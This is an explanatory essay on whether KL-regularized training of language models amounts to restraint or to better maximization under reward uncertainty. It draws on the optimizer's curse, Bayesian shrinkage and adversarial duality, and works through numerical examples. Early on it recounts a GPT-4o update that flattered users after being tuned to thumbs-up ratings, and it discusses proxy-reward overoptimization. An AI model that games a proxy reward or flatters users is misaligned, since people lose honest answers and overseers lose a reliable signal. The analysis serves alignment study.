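# Regularized optimization: restraint, or better maximization under uncertainty?

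## What regularized and mild optimization are, and why the difference matters

Regularized optimization means training a system to score well on some measure while penalizing it for a second quantity, usually its distance from an earlier version of itself or its lack of randomness. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of response that received higher rewards. Mild optimization is the idea, from AI safety theory, that a system should pursue its goal without pushing its score as high as possible. The two can look alike from the outside, because a regularized system ends up with a lower score than it could have reached and sometimes serves its designers better as a result. People disagree about whether regularization is restraint or full-strength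 maximization of a better objective.

### Proxy rewards and overoptimization

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and an action is a whole reply, so the model itself is the policy. The true reward is a number that would express exactly what the designers want from a reply, but nobody has it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model it as an unknown function and give the agent a proxy reward instead. A developer might build the proxy by fitting a neural network to people's choices between pairs of outputs, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The proxy could also be a count, such as the number of tests that a coding agent's software passes.

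A proxy can track the true reward well over familiar behaviour and badly beyond it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour replies that agree with them. The offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began a full rollback three days after completing the release.

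In *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert presents the episode as overoptimization, which means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. The label fits a little loosely, because OpenAI had combined several changes, and its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That describes a change of proxy as much as excessive optimization of a fixed one. Observing the point where the true reward starts to fall requires a true reward that can be measured. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) created an artificial one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans to supply the labels for training a proxy.

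### The regularized objective and its solution

The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π0, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The charge depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π0) = the sum over actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/π0(a))

In words: draw actions from the new policy, and average the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a language model, developers estimate the quantity by sampling replies from the model in training and scoring the same text under both models. Adding the charge to the proxy reward r gives the objective with a KL anchor:

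J(π) = (average of r under π) − β × KL(π‖π0)

The penalty strength β is a price, the amount of reward that one nat of departure costs. The policy that maximizes J has a simple form. Take each action's probability under the reference, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by whatever constant Z makes the results sum to one:

πᵦ(a) = π0(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the proof needs only one fact, that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(a) = β log(πᵦ(a)/π0(a)) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective, and for any policy π at all the terms in π0 cancel:

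J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖πᵦ)

The first term does not depend on π. The second term can only lower the score, and it has no effect exactly when π is πᵦ. So πᵦ is the unique best policy, and its score is β log Z.

For example, suppose the reference policy takes three actions with probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 5. A pure maximizer of the proxy would take the third action every time. With β = 1, the three products are 0.90 × e ≈ 2.45, 0.09 × e² ≈ 0.67 and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48. Dividing by their sum, about 4.60, gives the policy (0.53, 0.14, 0.32). The third action's probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.32 and stays there however long training continues.

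| β | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Average proxy reward | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no movement (π0) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 2.44 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 4.82 | 4.20 |
| 0 (pure maximizer) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 4.61 |

A large β leaves the policy almost where it began, and a small one lets it concentrate on the actions with the highest proxy reward. The change between the two is abrupt because β sits inside an exponential, so each extra β of reward multiplies an action's odds by e, about 2.7. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls the solution a "reward-tilted reference". Because the tilt multiplies the reference probabilities, an action with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward.

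An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Entropy measures how spread out a policy is, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. With k actions, the KL divergence from the uniform policy equals log k minus the entropy, so penalizing the divergence and rewarding entropy differ only by a constant. The choice of reference matters a good deal. In the example, an entropy bonus of strength 1 gives (0.02, 0.05, 0.94), because the uniform reference gives the third action a probability of one third before the tilt. An entropy bonus keeps a policy somewhat random but doesn't keep it close to any particular past behaviour.

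This mathematics originated outside language modeling. Dymetman traces the exponential form to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and to Ziebart's 2010 derivation of the entropy version. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, and they have also treated β as a setting to adjust in practice. Lambert notes that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence instead of a fixed β, and used a feedback controller to raise β when the policy had drifted too far and lower it when the policy had drifted too little.

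### Mild optimization

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated mild optimization with a powerful AI system that is asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a system that optimizes harder might go on to cover the galaxies in pink cars, or keep refining the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Yudkowsky listed about a dozen other names that people had proposed for the idea, including "soft optimization" and "regularized optimization". The shared name helps explain why people treat regularized and mild optimization as the same thing, but it does not show that they are.

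A modest goal is not enough to stop a system from optimizing hard. Suppose a system scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is, so a second pink car adds nothing. The system is never quite certain that the first car is pink, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance. A maximizer therefore still has a reason to paint spare cars, check its sensors and gather resources against accidents. Taylor et al. (2016) make the same point with an order for exactly 1,000 paperclips. The limit has to be on how hard the system tries, and they accordingly ask how to design systems that don't optimize more than they have to. One proposal is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a reference policy's actions.

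Taylor et al. were cautious about whether regularization solves the problem. They called it "conceptually relevant" and counted early stopping, which means ending training before the system fits its training data too closely, as an ad hoc form of mild optimization. They also pointed out that nobody knew how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard, because there was no settled measure of how hard a system optimizes.

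The KL divergence does not obviously fill that gap. It measures how far a policy has moved from the reference, and a policy can move far without gaining much reward. In the three-action example, a policy that always takes the second action is 2.41 nats from the reference and gets a proxy reward of 2. The policy (0.53, 0.14, 0.32) is 0.91 nats away and gets 2.44. If optimizing hard means getting a high proxy reward, this policy optimized harder even though it moved less.

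### A mild training procedure and a mild trained system

The word "mild" can describe the process that produces a system or the way the finished system pursues its aims. A KL anchor is part of the training process, where it limits how far training can shift the probabilities of the model's outputs. The formula does not refer to what the model is trying to do when it produces an output, or to whether it is trying to do anything.

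Regularized and mild optimization are easy to confuse, but a gentler training objective may not produce a gentler agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gives the main reason for doubt. Training may produce a system that is itself an optimizer, searching for ways to achieve its own objective, and the safety properties of the training objective may not transfer to that system. A gentler objective would make a gentler agent if a model trained to maximize a reward always acted to maximize that reward, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as a common belief.

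So either kind of mildness can occur without the other. Suppose the third action in the example is to launch a ruthless plan for getting the task done. The KL anchor cuts the frequency of that action from always to about a third of the time, but the plan is just as ruthless when the system does launch it. Conversely, training with no regularizer could in principle produce a system that paints one car and stops, if stopping was what earned the reward.

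Some training procedures are mild unintentionally. The *AISC team report*, from a group in the 2023 round of the AI Safety Camp research programme, observes that stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting a neural network, never quite reaches the minimum of the network's loss when its step size stays constant. Because each step uses a random sample of the data, the network's parameters end up scattered around the minimum. The search for parameters is therefore mild, but this tells us very little about whether the resulting network will make extreme plans.

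One kind may still lead to the other. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* claims that developers could easily write training objectives that push a learned planning algorithm towards soft optimization. But such an objective would have to reward softness in the planning itself, which ordinary KL regularization of a model's outputs was not designed to do.

### What is in dispute

The policy (0.53, 0.14, 0.32) is restrained with respect to the proxy reward, since it earns 2.44 where 5 was available. But it is not restrained with respect to the regularized objective, which it maximizes with a score of 1.53, compared with 1.13 for staying at the reference policy and 0.39 for always taking the third action. It remains open which objective should count as the one the designers are pursuing.

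The answer depends on why the penalty is there. The reference policy almost never takes the third action, so people may have judged few examples of it, and its proxy reward of 5 could be mostly error. If the penalty is meant to account for that possible error, then J is an uncertainty-adjusted objective, a proxy reward corrected for what the designers know or fear about its mistakes, and maximizing it is just competent maximization. Restraint would mean stopping short of the policy that is best even by the chooser's own corrected objective. Chess programs show how hard the two can be to tell apart. Programmers often limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent may search, and Taylor et al. suggest they do this because their actual goal, an opponent who is challenging but not too challenging, is hard to specify. A program that plays below its full strength may therefore be exactly what its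 programmers want.

If a regularizer only corrects the objective, even developers who care about nothing but performance have reason to use it, so persuading developers to use it adds little safety. If the benefit comes from restraint, someone has to accept a worse result by their own best estimate, and competition discourages that. Lambert reports that the team behind the language model GLM-5 removed the regularization penalty to speed up improvement.

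A rise in the true reward cannot by itself show whether regularization is restraint or better maximization, because proponents of both views expect one. Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, and that constraining its capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. A designer who knew the right amount and wanted those outcomes would impose the constraint out of self-interest, even though the argument reads like a case for restraint.

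There are four views of regularized optimization. On the better-maximization view, the regularizer corrects the proxy for its likely errors, and the system then maximizes without reserve. The *AISC team report* gives the principle behind this view, which is that maximizing expected utility is always optimal with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility. The restraint view is that it is safer to stop short of even the policy that looks best after every correction designers know how to make, because they cannot write down all the ways their proxy may be wrong. Abram Demski presses this worry in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. On the training-aid view, the penalty mainly keeps learning stable, and any gain in safety is a by-product. The fourth view is that restraint and better maximization differ only in wording, because any policy described as restrained can also be described as maximizing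 some suitably chosen objective.

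## The case for better maximization: averaging over what the true reward might be

The better-maximization view starts from a result in decision analysis, the study of choosing between options with imperfect information. The result is about what happens when someone estimates the value of every option and picks the one with the highest estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described a decision-maker with three options, each truly worth zero. The estimate of each option's value is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so none of the estimates is biased. But the decision-maker takes the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such draws averages 0.85. Picking the highest estimate therefore leads the decision-maker to expect 0.85, on average, from an option worth zero.

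The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. When they are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which they corrected in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007). The effect grows with the number of options. The highest of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible replies to any prompt.

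The general argument is short. Write the proxy reward as r(a) = v(a) + e(a), where v is the true reward and e is an error that averages zero for every action, whatever the true rewards happen to be. Call the action with the highest proxy reward "chosen" and the action with the highest true reward "best". Then, on average:

r(chosen) ≥ r(best) = v(best) ≥ v(chosen)

The left-hand inequality holds because no action has a higher proxy reward than the chosen one. The equality holds because the errors don't affect which action is truly best, so the error on that action averages zero. The right-hand inequality holds because no action has a higher true reward than the best one. Together, these steps show that the chosen action's true reward is on average no higher than its proxy reward, and usually lower.

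*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, equates the curse with the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law. Its example is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.

### Correcting the proxy before maximizing it

In Smith and Winkler's method, which they called "disciplined skepticism", the decision-maker starts by writing down a prior, a probability distribution over the true values, before seeing any estimates. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the estimates, and the decision-maker ranks the options by their posterior means, the average true value of each option given everything observed. Similar work appeared elsewhere around the same time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions an article published the year after Smith and Winkler's paper that used the same kind of analysis and was cited three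 times in two decades.

The *AISC team report* derives this cure for a proxy reward. Let m(a) be the average true reward of action a given all the proxy rewards. The rule is to choose the action with the highest m. Because the proxy rewards determine this choice, the true reward of the chosen action averages m by definition. The forecast is therefore right on average, which removes the curse. No other rule using the same information can do better on average, since it would choose an action whose m is equal or lower. The chosen action may still turn out badly on a given occasion.

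With normal distributions the correction is a single multiplication. If true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an action's error has standard deviation s, then

m(a) = r(a) / (1 + s²)

When s is the same for every action, every proxy reward shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking does not change. The corrected maximizer makes a more modest forecast but chooses the same action as the naive one. Gao and colleagues noticed that if all the error were of this kind, the true reward would keep rising as long as the proxy did. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so either the errors had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was at work. The optimizer's curse on its own therefore explains why the true reward falls short of the proxy, but not why further optimization lowers the true reward.

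The correction changes the decision when some scores are less reliable than others. Take a familiar action that people have judged many times and an unfamiliar one that they have hardly judged at all:

| Action | Proxy reward | Error s.d. | Share of the score kept | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The better maximizer takes the familiar action, although its proxy reward is 2 and the unfamiliar action's is 5. The unfamiliar action has about a 15% chance of being truly better, and its proxy reward would have to reach 16 for its expected true reward to match the familiar action's. An observer who saw only the proxy rewards would think the system had held back, but it chose the action that it expected to have the higher true reward.

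### High scores as evidence of error

In that example the chooser knew how reliable each score was. The AISC team also built toy examples in which the chooser sees only the scores. In one of them each action's error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that is itself drawn at random, usually small and occasionally large. Actions with large errors then produce most of the extreme scores, so a very high score suggests a large error. The team tried this with true rewards spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and with normally distributed ones. In both cases actions with moderate scores had the highest expected true reward, and for very high scores it fell back towards zero, the average over all actions.

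In another example, which the team named "Goodhart's rollercoaster", errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the true rewards again lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A score of 0.4 probably means a true reward near 0.4 and almost no error. A score of 0.6 is above the highest possible true reward, so it probably means a true reward near −0.4 and an error near 1. Expected true reward therefore climbs, drops and climbs again as the score rises, so a higher score can mean a lower expected true reward even when the score is not extreme.

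Whether this happens depends on the shapes of the distributions. The team varied how heavy the tails of the true rewards and the errors were, each separately. Heavier tails mean that very large values occur more often. The expected true reward stopped growing as the proxy grew only in certain combinations. In the others, a higher proxy score always meant a higher expected true reward, so a chooser who avoided high scores on principle would have done worse.

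These examples are the best argument that restraint is unnecessary. A mild optimizer should stop at a moderate score even when higher ones are available. In the examples where the expectation falls at high scores, an agent that simply maximizes m does this without being told to be mild.

### Beliefs that leave something out

All of this assumes that the chooser's beliefs are right. Suppose the chooser in the table thinks the unfamiliar action's error has a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 3. The chooser calculates a posterior mean of 2.5 and takes the unfamiliar action, but the average result is 0.5. The chooser makes the same mistake if it assumes any standard deviation below about 1.46, which is slightly less than half the true value.

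The AISC team describe a second level of Goodhart's law. The agent should maximize m as computed from ideal beliefs, but it has only estimated beliefs, so it maximizes a proxy for m, which is also subject to the curse. Placing a probability distribution over possible errors in the beliefs moves the problem up another level. The team doubt that further levels would help, because an agent that could improve its beliefs this way should have used the information when forming those beliefs. They still hope that one round of correction leaves a smaller gap than none. In a simulation with reliable "safe" actions and highly variable "unsafe" ones, the problem returned when the belief was approximate, which led them to consider soft optimization. They concluded that Bayesian reasoning can overcome Goodhart's law, but that the problem can return if the beliefs are misspecified.

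Misspecification is hard to avoid here, partly because the actions that look best tend to differ from the ones designers have data on. The correction then depends almost entirely on the prior. The team's best guess is that a good prior would have to include everything the designers know about where the proxy might break, even rules such as "don't kill people". *Embedded Agency* accepts the Bayesian answer in principle, if the probability distribution reflects the risks well enough, but adds that computing such answers is very often infeasible.

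*Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth, builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has many valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy depends on only some of the features. Maximizing the proxy drives every other feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still used for those features could raise the proxy instead.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y, whose sum is the true value. Limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best attainable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where the total was 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), where the total was 4.

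So an incomplete proxy does not always do harm, and Neth looks for the conditions under which it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had relied on a condition called Compactness, which Neth finds too weak in one way and too strong in another. It guarantees harm only if the neglected features can sink far enough, and it excludes any value function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth offers two replacements:

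- **Minimal Balance:** every truly best state keeps at least one neglected feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state that drives it to the minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

The world at (3, 3) meets both conditions, but the world at (2, 2) meets only Minimal Balance. The results describe where optimization ends up but don't establish how soon the harm begins.

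Neth's model mostly sets uncertainty aside, but it bears on the Bayesian solution. A chooser whose beliefs gave beauty its proper weight would not strip it away, so the harm comes from beliefs that omit a feature. Omitting a feature is much worse than getting a standard deviation wrong, because the error grows in the direction the optimizer pushes. Neth also considers "chill optimization", pursuing the best available proxy and stopping when true value starts to fall. Following this rule requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, and a maximizer with that knowledge would have the same reason to stop, so what sounds like restraint is consistent with maximization.

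### When a KL anchor can stand in for the correction

A standard reward model outputs one number per reply and, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out, no principled measure of how uncertain that number is. Developers can look for one, for instance by training several reward models and comparing their answers. A KL anchor does without it. To see what it uses instead, expand the KL divergence and regroup the terms of the objective:

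J(π) = average under π of [r(a) + β log π0(a)] + β × entropy of π

The bracketed term is the reward minus a penalty of β log(1/π0(a)), which is near zero for actions the reference policy almost always takes and large for actions it rarely takes. The term outside the bracket is an entropy bonus.

A KL penalty works well when the actions that are rare under the reference policy are also the ones the proxy misjudges. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes acceptability with a spurious score that strongly favours the rare output, giving proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A pure maximizer of the proxy always produces the rare output and scores 0.40 on acceptability, while the reference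 policy averages 0.74. Maximizing the proxy with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 raises the average to 0.86, close to the best possible 0.90.

If the reference probabilities of the best and worst outputs are swapped and nothing else changes, the reference policy averages 0.51, and the same anchor lowers the average to 0.42. The penalty no longer discourages the worst output because that output is no longer rare under the reference policy. Something similar could happen with flattery if the reference model already flatters people often.

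The familiar and unfamiliar actions from earlier show how close the match has to be. The Bayesian correction takes 0.4 off the familiar action's score and 4.5 off the unfamiliar one's, a difference of 4.1. If the reference policy takes the familiar action 99% of the time, the fees differ by 4.6β, so a β of about 0.89 reproduces the Bayesian gap. The table keeps that β and the familiar action as they are, and changes the action with the higher score:

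| Higher-scoring action | Proxy reward | Error s.d. | π0 | Posterior mean (familiar action: 1.6) | Its probability with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, unreliable score | 5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Rare, reliable score | 5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.23 |
| Common, unreliable score | 5 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.5 | above 0.99 |
| Rare, unreliable, higher score | 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

The last row seems to me the most worrying for anyone who reads a KL anchor as a Bayesian correction. The anchor treats the two rare actions the same, although one has a reliable score and the other doesn't, and a Bayesian would always take the reliable one.

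The Bayesian approach reduces the score by a fixed percentage, so doubling the score from 5 to 10 still gives a posterior mean of only 1.0. The anchor subtracts a fixed penalty of about 4.1, which a large enough error in the proxy outweighs.

### Two cases where restraint turned out to be estimation

Finance offers a close precedent. An investor who wants the least risky mix of stocks can estimate from past returns how the stocks move together, then compute the mix with the lowest variance. This mix often includes large short sales, which are bets against particular stocks. *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (Jagannathan and Ma, 2003) explained why forbidding short sales can lower risk even when the truly best portfolio would include them, in which case the ban should in theory raise risk.

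They show that the best portfolio under the constraint is also the best unconstrained portfolio for a different set of estimates, in which the suspiciously large ones have shrunk. Take two stocks with estimated variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance, the measure of how far they move together, of 1.5. The unconstrained solution puts 125% of the money in the safer stock and −25% in the riskier one. With short sales forbidden, everything goes into the safer stock. An unconstrained investor would choose the same portfolio after lowering the covariance to 1 and the riskier stock's variance to 3. If the original estimates were too high, as the largest estimates often are, the constraint has the same effect as using better estimates. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, in *A Note on “Risk reduction in large portfolios”*, later fixed a gap in the proofs that affected upper limits on holdings, and the propositions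 still hold.

The equivalence shows that the constraint can be read as a form of estimation, but it holds whether or not the adjusted estimates are more accurate. The fall in actual risk is the evidence that the estimation was good.

The other precedent comes from psychology. To predict which of two football teams will win, a person might count how many indicators favour each side (tallying) or use only the most reliable indicator that separates them (take-the-best). Both rules ignore information that linear regression uses, yet they sometimes predict better. Some psychologists concluded that ignoring information can be an advantage in itself.

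Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, disagreed. They began with a regression in which the direction of each indicator's effect is known, and added a prior that pulls every weight towards zero. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink but also become more equal, and only their relative sizes affect which team the model picks. With an infinitely strong prior, the model weights every indicator equally, which is the tallying heuristic. A different prior, which suppresses information about how the indicators overlap, leads to take-the-best in the same way.

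Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the prior on 20 datasets that researchers had used to compare such rules with regression. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20. The simple rules had done well because they approximated a sensible prior, and a prior that gave the data some influence predicted even better. If KL anchors work the same way, a direct estimate of each score's reliability should outperform a penalty on rarity.

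In both precedents, people eventually see the outcome. An investor sees stock returns and a forecaster sees match results, so each can check whether a stronger constraint or prior helped, and adjust it. AI designers often cannot observe the true reward, so they cannot check their choice of β in this way.

### The randomness that averaging cannot explain

The main technical objection to this reading of regularization is that maximizing expected true reward generally means taking the same action every time, whereas a KL-regularized policy spreads its probability over every action that the reference policy might take. Given the proxy rewards, a policy's expected true reward is the sum over actions of π(a) × m(a), which is a weighted average of the posterior means. Unless there are ties, this average is highest only when all the weight is on the action with the largest mean. *Will it Blend?*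 (2018), a paper on combining learned behaviours in reinforcement learning, similarly notes that ordinary reward maximization always has a solution without randomness, while a penalty for leaving a uniformly random reference can make the best policy random at any positive strength.

An action whose true reward is certainly 1.6 counts the same as one whose true reward is highly uncertain but averages 1.6. Uncertainty can justify choosing the familiar action over the unfamiliar one, because it can change which has the highest posterior mean, but no amount of it is a reason to choose the unfamiliar one some of the time.

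Averaging can therefore justify the regrouped objective's penalty on rare actions when rarer actions have less reliable scores, but it cannot justify the entropy bonus. Suppose the developer has already corrected the scores to 1.6 and 0.5 and then adds an entropy bonus of strength 1. The policy takes the familiar action 75% of the time and, by the developer's own corrected estimates, averages 1.33 instead of the 1.60 it would get by always taking that action.

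How much average reward the softening loses depends on the reference policy. Always taking the best action would earn the maximum reward, minus a penalty of β log(1/π0(best)). The anchored policy scores at least as well on J, so its average reward falls short of the maximum by at most that penalty. If the reference policy already takes the best action 99% of the time, the loss is at most about 0.01β, too small to matter in practice. If the best reply is one the reference policy would produce once in a million attempts, the limit rises to about 14β, and the loss could be serious.

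Hahami and colleagues examine a Bayesian version of the KL objective that averages over rewards at a different point in the calculation. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an action is optimal, and averages that probability over the possible rewards. The resulting policy is random, but it favors uncertain actions where a designer would want caution. For normally distributed beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β), which increases with uncertainty. The familiar action has a posterior variance of 0.2 and the unfamiliar one 0.9, and the unfamiliar action has the higher effective reward once β falls below about 0.32. To make uncertainty count against an action, Hahami and colleagues have to replace the average with an imagined adversary who picks the reward.

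## The case for better maximization: guarding against the worst reward

A chooser who maximizes the average over possible rewards never has a reason to randomize, but one who prepares for the worst of them sometimes does. Several papers published between 2014 and 2022 showed that training with a KL anchor already prepares for the worst in this way. The penalized objective J(π) equals the lowest average reward the policy π could get if an adversary altered the proxy rewards within certain limits. This equivalence, called a duality, gives the better-maximization view a way to explain the entropy bonus.

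### The adversary behind the penalty

Take a single decision. The designer picks a policy π. The adversary sees π and lowers the proxy reward of each action a by an amount Δ(a), where a negative amount is a raise. The adversary has to respect one limit:

sum over actions a of π0(a) × exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

This limit depends only on the reference policy and β. If the adversary changes nothing, every exponential is 1 and the sum is exactly 1, so the limit is already reached. The adversary can therefore lower one action's reward only by raising another's.

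To find how much damage the adversary can do, call the sum on the left S and define a new distribution q(a) = π0(a) × exp(Δ(a)/β) / S. Writing out the KL divergence of π from q gives

KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π0) − (average of Δ under π)/β + log S

A KL divergence is never negative, and log S is at most zero because S is at most 1. Rearranging,

average of Δ under π ≤ β × KL(π‖π0)

So the adversary can never take more than the KL penalty. It can take exactly that much by setting Δ(a) = β log(π(a)/π0(a)), which meets the limit because the terms of the sum are then the probabilities π(a). (If π rules some actions out, the adversary can only get as close as it likes.) Therefore

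lowest average of r − Δ under π = (average of r under π) − β × KL(π‖π0) = J(π)

This holds for every policy, so the policy that maximizes J also has the best worst case. Ortega and Lee published the result for a single decision in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), with a penalty on the adversary's changes instead of a hard limit.

### Hedging in the three-action example

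In the running example, the reference policy is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 5, and β is 1. The anchored policy is (0.53, 0.14, 0.32). The adversary responds by raising the first reward by 0.53 and lowering the second by 0.47 and the third by 3.47. This makes all three actions worth about 1.53, which is the policy's score on J. The table compares the anchored policy with some alternatives.

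| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average after the adversary's worst changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Always action 2 | 2.00 | −0.41 |
| Always action 3 | 5.00 | 0.39 |
| Reference policy | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Anchored policy (0.53, 0.14, 0.32) | 2.44 | 1.53 |

A mixture of the three actions guarantees a reward of 1.53, while no single action guarantees more than 0.89, because the adversary can't cut all three rewards at once. If the designer always takes the third action, the adversary concentrates on that action and cuts its reward from 5 to about 0.39. If the designer mixes the actions, the adversary has to spread its cuts and offset them by raising the reward of an action that the policy takes about half the time.

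Under the equal rewards of 1.53, every policy averages 1.53, including one that always takes the second action. The anchored policy is therefore optimal, but these rewards alone give no reason to prefer it. The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, always playing rock does as well as any other strategy, but only an even mixture is safe against every opponent. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call the equality of the altered rewards the indifference condition and use it to check that a computed policy is optimal.

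Hedging works only if the adversary has to fix the rewards before seeing which action the policy draws. If the adversary could wait, it would cut the drawn action's reward by the most the limit allows for that action alone, β log(1/π0(a)). The anchored policy would then average only 0.54, and always taking the first action would be better. The gap between 1.53 and 0.54 is 0.98 before rounding, which is exactly the policy's entropy. So on the worst-case reading, the entropy bonus is the value of drawing the action after the adversary has committed.

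That order of moves is realistic for a chatbot. The mistakes in a finished reward model don't depend on which reply the chatbot samples, and over many prompts the mixture limits how often a particular mistake does harm. This is less reassuring for a single high-stakes decision, because only one action is taken and its result isn't averaged with those of the others.

### The general theorems and the guarantee

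Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved the duality for long sequences of decisions and for many penalties besides KL. They describe a policy by μ, the share of time (with later steps counting for less) that it spends on each combination of situation and action. The objective R(μ) can be any concave function of those shares, apart from a technical continuity condition. Concave means, roughly, that blending two patterns of behaviour never scores less than the blend of their scores. Their first theorem is

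max over μ of R(μ) = min over r′ of [RL(r′) + (−R)\*(−r′)]

Here r′ is the reward the adversary substitutes, and RL(r′) is the most any policy could obtain if r′ were the reward. The last term is the adversary's penalty for choosing r′. The star marks a convex conjugate, which here is the largest amount by which R(μ) can exceed the average of r′ under μ. The adversary's aim is to make rewards low everywhere, but the penalty rises as r′ falls below the original reward.

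For one decision with a KL anchor, the charge is β × [sum of π0(a) × exp((r(a) − r′(a))/β) − 1]. If the adversary in the example sets every reward to 1, the best policy earns 1 and the charge is 0.69, for a total of 1.69. If it sets every reward to 2, the charge is −0.38 and the total is 1.62. The total is lowest, at 1.53, when the adversary sets every reward to 1.53 and the charge is zero.

Their second theorem is that if μ\* maximizes R and r\* is the adversary's best choice, then μ\* is also an optimal policy for the reward r\* with no penalty. This is probably the strongest formal statement of the better-maximization view, since it makes a regularized system an ordinary maximizer of a more pessimistic reward. But being optimal for r\* can sometimes mean little. In the three-action example, r\* is the same for every action, so every policy is optimal for it.

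Brekelmans and colleagues turned the adversary's penalty for altering rewards into the hard limit used above, which let them describe the exact set of altered rewards that a given β and π0 allow. They also state a guarantee that for any true reward in this set, the policy's average true reward is at least its score on J. They mapped the adversary's changes square by square in a small grid world, where an agent received a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and -1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for stepping towards it and raised the reward for stepping towards the water. Stronger regularization made the policy robust to larger changes but lowered its guaranteed score.

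The guarantee covers only rewards in the adversary's set. Within that set, the adversary can lower an action's reward by at most β log(1/π0(a)), the same rarity penalty that appears when the KL objective is regrouped. In the example, this limit is 0.11 for the first action, 2.41 for the second and 4.61 for the third. The set also requires any cut to be offset by a raise elsewhere, so it excludes the kind of error people usually worry about, in which the proxy is right about the first two actions and overrates only the third. With such an error, the anchored policy still averages at least 1.53 if the third action is truly worth about 2.18 or more. If the third action is truly worth 0, the policy averages 0.82, which is worse than the reference policy's 1.08.

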